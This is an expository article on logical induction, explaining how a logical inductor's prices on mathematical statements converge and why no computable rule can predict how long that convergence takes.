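# How fast logical induction converges on a single statement, and what that means for bounded reasoners

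## Logical inductors and the meaning of "undecidable"

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a computer procedure that runs forever. Each day it assigns a probability to every statement in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as newly proved theorems come in.

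"Logical Induction" proves that the probability a logical inductor assigns to each statement eventually settles on a final value, but not how long this takes. The probability of a particular statement might be close to its final value tomorrow, or it might stay far off for the next billion days. The time it takes matters to anyone who wants to use the procedure to model a reasoner with finite time and computing power.

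### Uncertainty about facts that are already fixed

Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten, as Yuan (2016) describes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The digit is fixed, though, and a long enough calculation would reveal it. No such calculation is in sight. The record run described in Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* produced 314 trillion digits and took one server 110 days, and Yuan's digit lies more than 10^85 times further out. Even the one-in-ten probability is a guess, because mathematicians suspect but have not proved that all digits of π appear equally often in the long run (Eurasia Review, *Pi*, December 2026).

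Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of doubt from the ordinary kind with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we don't know its input, which might depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result, for example because the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking alone could remove only the second kind of uncertainty, which is called logical uncertainty.

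Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a digit of π that it has not yet computed. One of the theory's basic rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, since B holds in every case where A does. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and let φ be the statement that it is. Because φ follows from arithmetic, "1+1=2" implies φ. Anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must then be certain of φ too, and must give the other nine digits probability zero. A reasoner that obeys the rules of probability therefore already knows every consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. As Yuan explains, such a reasoner can be uncertain only about statements that its axioms neither prove nor disprove, and statements about the digits of π are not among them.

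This is an old difficulty, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in terms of money. To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would first have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, argued that the difficulty is entirely general, because it arises wherever evidence entails a hypothesis and the person weighing the evidence hasn't noticed. Savage's digit is a mild case in one respect, since an algorithm for finding it exists but is too expensive to run. In other cases, nobody knows an algorithm for telling whether the hypothesis follows, or somebody does but the person who has to decide doesn't.

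The usual defence of the probability rules makes matters worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone whose betting prices break the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookie can do this to anyone who is ignorant of a single logical fact that the bookie knows, so no finite reasoner is safe from every bookie. Suppose I sell tickets for 10 cents that pay a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A customer who has computed the digit and found a 7 makes 90 cents from me on every ticket.

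Several authors have proposed suspending the rule about implications until someone has proved the implication. The theory then no longer requires omniscience, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found. Logical induction addresses this by keeping the Dutch book argument but limiting the bookies' computing power.

### The parts of a logical inductor

Logical induction starts from a *theory*, written Γ, which is a consistent set of axioms for proving statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

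A *deductive process* is a computable source that releases the theory's theorems gradually. By day n it has released a finite set of them, D_n, and it never withdraws one. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A "day" is one round of the procedure, and day 1,000 may take far more computing than day 10.

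Each day the reasoner posts a *price* for every statement. The price of φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it is also the reasoner's probability for φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.75 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents. The sequence of daily prices is a *market*, and a computer program must be able to generate it.

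A *trader* is a betting strategy that buys and sells at those prices. On day n it computes which statements to trade and how many shares of each, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. It must do this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. One example trader in *Logical Induction* compares the price of φ with the price of the equivalent statement "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ". Whether φ is true or false, the two holdings cancel out, and the trader keeps δ² dollars. If the market never closed a gap of 10 cents, the trader would make one cent a day at no risk.

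That trader's orders shrink continuously to zero as the gap closes, and Garrabrant and colleagues require every trader to be continuous in this way because some statements are about the market itself. An example is the statement χ, "the price of χ is below 50 cents". At any price under 50 cents χ is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling. A trader that could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would have a profitable order at every possible price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must place no order at some price in between. LIA, the inductor that the 2016 paper constructs, depends on finding prices of this kind each day.

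Many statements are still unproved on any given day, so we judge whether a trader has beaten the market by valuing its holdings in every *world* that is still possible. A world marks each statement as true or false. It is possible on day n if it respects the ordinary meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything in D_n as true. This test is deliberately weak, because a limited reasoner can't immediately tell which worlds are contradictory. A world in which 1+1 is not 2 passes until the deductive process has released "1+1=2" or statements that imply it through these connectives alone.

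In a world W, a share of φ bought on day i gains W(φ) − P_i(φ), where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth in W is the sum of these gains over all its trades to date. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds possible on those days, is bounded below but not above.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The central theorem of the 2016 paper is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The criterion alone implies that the price of each statement converges. Polynomial time is a convenient choice but not an essential one. For example, allowing only traders that run in time n^2 would give a cruder but faster inductor.

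### A market that loses 50 cents a day

The simplest market that fails the criterion keeps the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can exploit it by buying one share a day.

Suppose the deductive process first releases "1+1=2" on day 100. Until then, worlds in which the statement is false remain possible, and in those worlds the trader loses 50 cents a day. Its largest possible loss comes on day 99, when it holds 99 shares that cost $49.50 and may be worth nothing. On day 100 those worlds are ruled out. Every share is now worth a dollar in every remaining world, and the trader, which has paid $50 for 100 shares, is $50 ahead. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, so its profit reaches $500 by day 1,000 and $500,000 by day one million, and it keeps growing without limit. In general, if the release comes on day t, the trader never has more than t/2 dollars at stake. It therefore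 exploits the market, because its possible loss is bounded and its profit is not.

This market fails the criterion because its price stays at 50 cents for ever. If the price instead stayed at 50 cents until day 999,999 and then jumped to a dollar, the trader's profit would stop just short of $500,000. Because that profit is finite, this trader would no longer exploit the market. The criterion therefore allows a long stretch of bad prices, even on a statement that schoolchildren know to be true, as long as the stretch ends.

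### Provable, refutable and independent statements

A statement is *provable* if the theory proves it, *refutable* if the theory proves its negation, and *independent* if the theory does neither. A consistent theory never proves both a statement and its negation.

Whether a statement is provable or refutable in PA doesn't depend on what anyone knows. For example, ten statements each give a different digit for the 10^100th place of π. A computer could in principle calculate the digit, and PA can reproduce any such finite calculation as a proof. So exactly one of the ten statements is provable and the other nine are refutable, though no one knows which one is provable. As simpler examples, "1+1=2" is provable and "1+1=3" is refutable.

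The classic independent statement is "PA is consistent", meaning that no proof from the axioms of PA ends in a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that PA does not prove this statement if PA is consistent. PA does not refute it either. A program could run through every proof from PA, one after another, and print a 0 if it ever met a contradiction. Refuting the statement would amount to proving that this program prints a 0. If PA is consistent, the program never does. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) explains that PA cannot then prove that it does, because "it never prints a 0" is true of the ordinary whole numbers, as the axioms of PA are, and so is compatible with those axioms. This argument assumes that PA is true of the ordinary whole numbers, which few mathematicians doubt.

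Independence is relative to a theory. If "PA is consistent" is added to PA as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that statement in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose the market prices an independent statement, "PA is consistent", at 50 cents forever, and the trader from the last example buys a share every day. The deductive process never releases the statement or its negation, so worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both remain possible every day. The trader's possible profit grows without bound, but so does its possible loss. Because the possible loss is unbounded, this trader does not exploit the market and does not force it to change the price.

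The criterion still constrains the prices of statements that never pay out, by tying them to each other. *Logical Induction* gives the example of two statements that can't be proved individually, though the theory proves that at least one is true. A statement and its negation make such a pair. If "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Exactly one of the two is true in any possible world, so the bundle is immediately worth $10, even without a proof of either. A market that kept offering those prices would lose money without limit, which the criterion forbids.

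### Two senses of one word

Logicians often call an independent statement "undecidable", but computer scientists use the same word for something else. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012), a survey of examples from across mathematics, compares the two uses.

In the axiomatic sense, a single statement is undecidable if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. For example, "PA is consistent" is undecidable in PA. In the algorithmic sense, a family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is true of the halting problem, the family of all questions of the form "does this program ever stop?"

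A single question cannot be undecidable in the algorithmic sense. To answer "Is PA consistent?", we can write one program that prints "yes" and stops, and another that prints "no" and stops. One of them is correct, so the question is decidable. We have not said which one, but the definition requires only that a correct algorithm exist, as Poonen points out. The same argument works for any finite list of questions, as *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) explains in an appendix. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible lists of answers, and a program can print the correct one. The argument fails for infinitely many questions because a finite program cannot store an arbitrary infinite list of answers and needs a method for computing them.

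The two senses are still connected. If a theory proves only true answers and settles every question in some infinite family, an algorithm can answer each question by running the deductive process until the answer appears. If the theory left only finitely many questions unsettled, one could write those answers into the program by hand and use the same method for the rest. So whenever a family is algorithmically undecidable, a theory that proves only true answers leaves infinitely many of its questions open. However, a theory's failure to settle one statement does not imply that a family containing it is algorithmically undecidable, and a question can be easy for an algorithm to answer even when the theory cannot prove the answer. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives a recent example in its title.

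In the discussion of logical inductors, an "undecidable" statement is an independent one. "PA is consistent" poses no algorithmic obstacle of its own, since it is trivial to write a program that posts a price of $1 for it every day.

### Settling time and error count

Since the price of each statement converges, we can ask how long convergence takes. For a statement φ, let P_∞(φ) be the limit of its price, and let ε be a fixed tolerance, say 0.1. A day is an *error* if the price of φ on that day differs from P_∞(φ) by more than ε.

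The *settling time* is the last day with an error. The *error count* is the total number of days with an error. If there are no errors, both are zero.

In an invented example, the price of a provable statement is 0.50, 0.93, 0.70, 0.96, 0.97, 0.85, 0.98 and 0.99 on the first eight days, then stays at or above 0.99 and settles on 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the errors fall on days 1, 3 and 6, so the error count is 3 and the settling time is 6. With a tolerance of 0.2, day 6 no longer counts as an error, so the error count drops to 2 and the settling time to 3.

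The error count can never exceed the settling time, because there are only so many days up to the last error. In the other direction there is no limit at all:

| Invented market | Days with an error | Error count | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1, 10, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 |

Both markets satisfy a guarantee of at most five errors. A user of market A could conclude from it, after the fifth error, that no more would follow. A user of market B who looked at the price on day 999,999 would have seen good prices for 989,999 days in a row, yet the next day's price would be an error. This user also knows the final value, whereas someone watching the price of an open question does not know where it will settle, and so cannot tell which past prices were errors.

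Error here means distance from the final price. For an independent statement, the final price is not the truth value, so a user may be in doubt even after the market has settled completely.

For a given inductor and tolerance, the settling time of one statement is a single whole number, so some program prints it, just as one of the two programs above prints the right answer about PA. Any obstacle to computing settling times must therefore concern a rule that works for many statements.

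## What the probability of a single statement settles on

Settling times and error counts both measure distance from a statement's final price, so they make sense only if that price exists. In a logical inductor, every statement has a final price. It is 1 if the theory proves the statement, 0 if the theory refutes it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory does neither, even when nearly every mathematician believes the statement. Each proof shows that if the price did anything else, some trader could exploit the market.

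### Why every price converges

If the price of a statement φ never settled, then for some price p and margin ε, it would be below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the price would keep falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below p − ε and sell it the next time the price rose above p + ε, making more than 2ε, or 20 cents in this example, on each trade. The trader would need no information about φ, because the profit would be the same whether φ is true or false.

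Garrabrant and colleagues have to repair this sketch in two places. A trader that buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1 cents breaks the rule that orders must vary continuously with the price, so their trader phases its orders in. With the numbers above, it buys nothing at 45 cents or more. As the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, it buys a growing fraction of the amount it needs to reach one full share, and at 40 cents or less it buys the whole amount. At 43 cents the fraction is two fifths, so a trader that owns nothing buys 0.4 of a share. The trader sells in the same gradual way, starting as the price rises above 55 cents and selling its whole holding at 60 cents or more.

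The other repair limits the trader to holding at most one share. Without this limit, a trader might buy and sell 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and so on, making money on every batch. But when it holds 1,000 shares bought at 40 cents, it has $400 at stake and only $22 of earlier profit to offset the loss if φ is false. With the next batch, it has $4,000 at stake against $222. Its possible loss grows without bound, so by definition it does not exploit the market, however much it earns.

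A trader that always holds between zero and one share can't lose more than p dollars, which is 50 cents here. It buys for at most 45 cents a share and sells for at least 55, so each complete swing earns it at least 10 cents. Infinitely many swings would earn it an unlimited amount in every possible world. A logical inductor rules this out, so the price must converge.

There is one such trader for each choice of φ, p and ε, with the three values written into its program. Nobody has to know in advance which of them would profit, because the criterion rules out profit for all of them. The proof doesn't depend on whether the theory proves or refutes φ, so it also covers independent statements. However, it doesn't give a bound on when the probability settles.

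### Provable and refutable statements

Suppose the theory proves φ but the price of φ settles at 90 cents. A trader can exploit this market by buying a share of φ every day, as the earlier trader did with "1+1=2". If it starts once the deductive process has released φ and the price is close to its limit, it gains about 10 cents a day forever. It would profit in the same way from any limit below $1. If the theory refutes φ, a trader that sells a share every day would profit from any limit above $0.

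A much cruder procedure also gets these two cases right. It gives every statement probability 0 and raises that probability to 1 if a proof turns up. But it fails on independent statements. For example, it would leave both "PA is consistent" and its negation at 0 forever, although one of them must be true.

A logical inductor avoids this because its limiting prices are also additive. If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side, sell the more expensive one and repeat the trade every day. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that these properties together make the limiting prices a probability distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result limit coherence.

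The distribution is over the *completions* of the theory. A completion labels every statement in the language true or false, without contradicting the theory or itself. PA has infinitely many completions, because each independent statement can be labeled either way. P_∞(φ) is the total weight of the completions that label φ true. The limiting prices therefore obey the rule about implications, which no finite reasoner can follow, so the inductor becomes logically omniscient only in the limit.

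### Independent statements

Coherence alone allows a limiting price of 0 or 1 for an independent statement φ. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out 0 using a trader with one dollar to spend. When the price of φ falls below 1/2, the trader buys one share for at most 50 cents. When the price falls below 1/4, it buys another for at most 25 cents, and so on each time the price halves.

| Price of φ falls below | Shares held | Total spent, at most | Profit if φ is true, at least |
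|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.88 | $2.12 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | $1.00 | $9.00 |

If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a dollar in all. The theory never refutes φ, so on every day some possible world makes φ true and every one of those shares worth a dollar. The trader's possible profit would be unbounded and its possible loss only a dollar, which the criterion forbids. So the limit is above 0. A trader that sells as the price approaches 1 shows in the same way that the limit is below 1. (In the full proof, both traders phase their orders in continuously.)

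The trader in the earlier example, which bought "PA is consistent" at 50 cents every day, failed because it risked an unlimited amount. This trader succeeds because the prices it pays shrink fast enough that it risks only a dollar in total. If the price of φ settled at one in a million, however, it would stop after 19 shares, and its possible profit would stay under $19. So the argument shows that the limit isn't 0, but not that it is near 1/2.

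The theorem also covers only the limit. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to assign probabilities 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. A logical inductor may break this rule on any given day, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it remains a logical inductor when its prices are changed on finitely many days. For example, someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

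For the limit itself, they prove a more precise result, the *Occam bounds*. For every independent statement φ,

C·2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)).

Here C is a positive constant, the same for every statement. The *prefix complexity* of φ, written κ(φ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print φ. It measures how much information a statement contains, which may be much less than the statement's length. For example, a million-character statement that repeats one clause has a small κ because a short loop can print it, while a statement of the same length with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself. Choosing a different computer changes κ by at most a fixed number of bits, and adjusting C compensates for the change.

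Each extra bit of complexity halves the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1, so the guarantee is stronger for simpler statements, in the spirit of Occam's razor. But it is very weak in absolute terms. If the shortest program that prints φ has 1,000 bits, the bounds guarantee only that the limit is at least about C × 10^−301 away from 0 and 1.

### A true statement that never becomes certain

If PA is consistent, then the statement "PA is consistent" is independent of PA, and the probability that an inductor over PA assigns to it settles at some value below 1, which a designer can choose. The false statement "PA is inconsistent" therefore keeps a positive probability however long the inductor runs. A logical inductor's probabilities settle on the truth only for statements that can be proved or refuted.

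Logicians define truth relative to a model, which gives "true" a precise meaning even for a statement that the axioms leave open. A *model* of PA is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the *standard model*. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than any of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves exactly the statements that are true in all of its models, so an independent statement is true in some models and false in others.

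As a statement of arithmetic, "PA is consistent" means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. This is true of the ordinary numbers. It is false in some nonstandard models, because one of the extra elements fits the arithmetical definition of such a code. That element isn't an ordinary number, so it doesn't correspond to a proof that anyone could write down.

Each completion of PA is the full list of statements true in some model. A limiting price of 0.7 for "PA is consistent" therefore means that models without a coded contradiction carry 70% of the weight. If truth means truth in all models, there is nothing wrong with this price. The theorems of PA hold in every model, so an inductor can't learn from them which model we have in mind. But when mathematicians ask whether PA is consistent, they are asking about ordinary numbers and actual proofs. By that standard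 PA is consistent, so the limiting price is too low by 0.3.

### Could another method do better?

The inductor seems not to use all the evidence for the consistency of PA. For each number n, a finite calculation shows that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction, and PA can reproduce that calculation. The probability of each of these instances goes to 1, while the probability of the general statement stays below 1. A person who had checked many instances might well become more and more confident in the general statement.

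*Gaifman's condition* makes this idea a requirement. The probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. If every instance is certain, the general claim must be certain too. Gaifman and Snir (1982) include the condition in their definition of probability in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. They wanted probabilities for empirical hypotheses, such as claims about an endless series of coin tosses, and gave every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start.

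Gaifman's condition demands far too much of a reasoner that has to find out which arithmetical statements are true. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that any coherent assignment of probabilities that meets the condition and gives probability 1 to PA's theorems must also give probability 1 to every statement true of the natural numbers and 0 to every false one. The proof starts with claims that some number has a property one can check by calculation. If some number has the property, PA proves the claim, so the claim has probability 1. If no number has it, PA refutes every instance, and the condition forces the claim's probability to be 0. This also settles the negations of these claims, and the same step then settles statements with two layers of "for every" and "there is", then three, and so on.

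Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetical statements. Any assignment that meets Gaifman's condition over PA would define that set, so no formula can define such an assignment either. But a formula can define the limit of any computable sequence of prices, so no computable procedure, including a logical inductor, can have limiting prices that meet the condition.

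Without the condition, Mercier and colleagues find assignments that a computable procedure can approach in the limit. One of their constructions goes through a list of all statements and accepts each one unless PA and the statements already accepted refute it. The result is coherent, but it depends on the order of the list. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, the procedure ends up certain of it. Non-dogmatism prevents such mistakes in a logical inductor.

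Mercier and colleagues also prove that no program can compute, to any desired accuracy, a coherent assignment that gives every theorem of PA probability 1. The limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA form such an assignment, so no program can compute them to any desired accuracy. One can only watch the prices approach their limits, which Mercier and colleagues consider unsatisfactory. At no finite stage does one know how close the current price is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but know from large-sample theory how fast to expect convergence.

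A weaker requirement might be enough. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* why one would want such a requirement. A reasoner that starts with probability 0 for "all ravens are black" can never learn it, however many black ravens it sees. They construct a probability assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition and can learn general hypotheses in the limit. But they also note that the condition conflicts with being non-dogmatic, which means giving every satisfiable statement a positive probability. In arithmetic, for example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of PA, but Gaifman's condition forces its probability to be 0.

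A more modest requirement is that the probability of every true Π1 statement approach 1. A Π1 statement is a general claim whose instances can each be checked by calculation, such as "PA is consistent" or Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This requirement is easy to meet on its own, since a program can presume each such claim true until it finds a counterexample.

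The trouble comes from more complicated statements, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers later developed logical induction. According to *New report* (2014), MIRI's announcement of their paper, any computable method that meets the demand and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", followed by a condition that can be checked. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

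A statement about its own price shows how this can happen. Let σ be the statement "for every day, there is a later day on which the price of σ is below one cent". This statement is Π2 because the prices are computable.

Suppose σ is false. Then from some day N on, the price of σ never drops below one cent. This is a true Π1 statement, since one can check each day's price by calculation, so the method must become certain of it. But the statement implies that σ is false, so the price of σ must go to 0, which contradicts its staying at one cent or more.

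So σ is true, which means its price falls below one cent again and again. If the price converges, its limit is at most one cent, and the method ends up at least 99% confident that a true statement is false.

The argument still works if one cent is replaced with 2^−1,000,000 dollars, which takes only a few more symbols to write. The statement remains short and true, but its limiting probability becomes extremely small. For a sufficiently small threshold, this violates the Occam bounds, which guarantee a short statement a much higher probability. A computable, coherent method therefore cannot both become certain of every true Π1 statement and satisfy the Occam bounds. Logical inductors satisfy the bounds. They stay unsure about the consistency of PA, but they never come as close to ruling out a simple truth as methods that become certain of every true Π1 statement must. Garrabrant and colleagues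 also cite Sawin and Demski's work as showing that no computable procedure can approximate the probabilities that Hutter and colleagues proposed.

### How convergence can fail

An ordinary Bayesian reasoner's probabilities need not settle as proofs accumulate. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a mathematician whose beliefs are a computable probability assignment that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0. When shown a proof of a theorem, the mathematician updates by Bayes' rule, discarding the possibilities in which the theorem is false and rescaling the rest. A "troll" chooses which theorems of PA to show the mathematician, and in what order.

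Suppose the troll wants to lower the mathematician's belief in some statement x. The mathematician must assign some theorem t a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, the mathematician's probabilities given x would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable statement. They would then provide an algorithm for telling the two apart, and no such algorithm exists for PA.

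The troll now proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one. Updating on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x. The cases where x is false are unaffected, so the odds on x fall by at least half. If x started at even odds, ten such theorems bring its probability below 0.1%.

To raise the odds of x again, the troll proves theorems of the form "c implies x", where c is a refutable statement that the mathematician finds fairly plausible if x is false. Twenty such theorems, each at least doubling the odds, can raise the probability of x from about 0.1% to over 99.9%. Demski credits this version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. For some independent statements, a troll can repeat the cycle forever, so the mathematician's probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 and never settles.

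Demski gives the Banach–Tarski theorem as a real example of a theorem that might work this way. It is the result that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who learns of the theorem may come to doubt the axiom.

The probability of a statement does settle if the mathematician eventually sees it proved or refuted, but a troll can first make the mathematician almost certain of the wrong answer. Demski worries less about an actual saboteur than about a reasoner misleading itself through its choice of which proofs to look for. In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski points out that a troll too weak to find theorems that halve the odds can still succeed with theorems that shift them less.

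The mathematician's weakness is to consider only that each theorem is true, and not how it came to be shown. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every statement a positive probability. He samples statements from it one after another, rejecting any that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats the resulting infinite sequence as a guess about the order in which true statements are announced. When the fifth theorem, t, is announced, the reasoner updates on "the fifth announcement is t", rather than just on "t is true".

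This change defeats the troll because, as long as φ is undecided, the chance that it is the next announcement is at least μ(φ). The probability of φ therefore never falls below μ(φ) during that time. For the same reason, it never rises above 1 − μ(¬φ), where ¬φ is the negation of φ. If μ(φ) is 0.001, for example, no sequence of proofs can push the probability of φ below 0.001 without refuting φ.

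The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. For any φ, there is a finite set of statements, including φ, so large that the lottery will almost certainly draw φ before it draws anything outside the set. A finite set has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day no proof will rule out any more of them. From then on, the probability of φ barely moves. The limit depends only on which theorems are eventually announced. If these are exactly the theorems of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over the completions of PA, as it is for a logical inductor. The reasoner is always certain that every statement or its negation will eventually be announced. This is wrong for independent statements, but it doesn't prevent convergence.

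Logical inductors resist trolls in a different way. The construction works for any deductive process, including a troll that reads the latest prices and picks the most misleading theorem to release next. The price of a statement can't keep swinging in response, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying low and selling high. A comment on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* describes logical induction as untrollable but not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution. Its prices on any given day may break the rules of probability, and it does not revise them by Bayes' rule when a new theorem arrives.

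## Why no rule can say in advance how long to wait

No computer program can take any statement and any tolerance and return a day after which the statement's price stays that close to its limit, so there is no general way to compute when to start trusting the price of an open conjecture. No such program exists even for provable statements, whose limit is always 1.

### The proof from the halting problem

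Let f be a rule that takes a statement φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day. Call f a *waiting rule* if, for every φ that the theory proves, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). For instance, if a waiting rule returns day 500 for "1+1=2" and a tolerance of 0.01, the price of "1+1=2" must be above 99 cents from day 501 on. A waiting rule may overestimate the wait by any amount, and it may return any day for statements the theory doesn't prove.

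Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* says that no waiting rule is computable. It applies to every logical inductor over a theory that, like PA, can reproduce any finite calculation as a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by contradiction. They suppose that someone has a program for f and use it to build another program, which determines whether the theory proves a given statement φ. The new program runs two searches side by side:

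- The *proof search* goes through the theory's proofs one by one, looking for a proof of φ. If it finds one, the program answers "provable".
- The *price search* looks for a tolerance 1/b, where b is a whole number, and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If it finds them, the program answers "not provable".

If the theory proves φ, the proof search eventually succeeds. Because f is a waiting rule, the price search never succeeds, so the program outputs "provable".

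If the theory doesn't prove φ, the proof search never ends, so the answer has to come from the price search. Non-dogmatism guarantees that the price of φ converges to a limit below 1. Suppose the limit is 0.9996. The search may fail at tolerances of 1/100 and 1/1,000, because the price eventually stays above 0.99 and 0.999. At a tolerance of 1/10,000 it will succeed, because it needs a late enough day with a price of 0.9999 or less, and there are infinitely many such days. The limit isn't known in advance, so the program has to try every tolerance, checking more values of b and more days on each round. If the price of an unprovable statement could converge to 1, this search might never end.

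The program would therefore give the right answer for every statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for arithmetic. A program that did it for PA would solve the halting problem, because PA proves "this program stops" for exactly those programs that do stop. So f can't be computable.

A better algorithm or a faster computer wouldn't let any program predict the waits, because the proof covers every logical inductor, however much computing it does each day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing an inductor does each day and the number of days it needs to converge, but they leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem.

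### One fixed tolerance is already too much

This proof needs a rule that works at every tolerance, however small. A user might be content with a weaker rule, such as one that gives a day after which the price of a provable statement stays above 75 cents. *Logical Induction* doesn't discuss these weaker rules, but the following derivation from its definitions and theorems shows that they aren't computable either.

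Suppose a computable rule f returns a day for each statement, and the price of every provable φ is above 3/4 on all days after f(φ). Given any φ and its negation ¬φ, look for either of two things:

- a day after f(φ) on which the price of φ is 3/4 or less, in which case the answer is "not provable";
- a day after f(¬φ) on which the price of ¬φ is 3/4 or less, in which case the answer is "not refutable".

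This search always ends. The limiting prices of φ and ¬φ add up to $1, so from some day on, their daily prices add up to less than $1.50 and can't both be above 75 cents.

The search would end with "not refutable" for every φ the theory proves, because it can't end with "not provable" for those. It would end with "not provable" for every φ the theory refutes, because the theory then proves ¬φ. For an independent φ, it could end either way.

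No algorithm can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, as the logician Raymond Smullyan showed in 1958. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, applies the result to question-answering systems such as language models. The limit holds even if the system can decline to answer about statements that are neither provable nor refutable.

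No algorithm can always stop and correctly separate provable statements from refutable ones. Suppose A were such an algorithm, with the outputs "not provable" and "not refutable", and let ρ be the statement "A outputs 'not provable' when given ρ". Since A always stops, PA can reproduce its run on ρ and so either proves or refutes ρ. If A outputs "not provable", then ρ is true and PA proves it, so the output is wrong. If A outputs "not refutable", then ρ is false and PA refutes it, so the output is again wrong.

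Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, works with a stronger version of this fact. If two programs generate lists that don't overlap, one containing every provable statement of PA and the other every refutable one, then an algorithm can compute a statement that is on neither list. Likewise, for any proposed waiting rule, one can write a program that produces a statement on which the rule fails.

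This works even if the rule only has to say when provable statements will stay above one cent. Let p be a program that contains a copy of its own code, a standard programming trick. For each of the 101 statements from "p prints 0" to "p prints 100", p computes the day that the rule returns and searches later days for a price of one cent or less. As soon as it finds such a price for any of the statements, it prints the number in that statement and stops.

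PA proves that at most one of the 101 statements is true, so their limiting prices add up to at most $1. At least one limit must therefore be below one cent, so p's search ends. Suppose p prints 37. PA can reproduce the run, so "p prints 37" is provable. Yet the price of that statement was one cent or less on a day when, according to the rule, it should already have been above one cent for good.

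### One statement and a general rule

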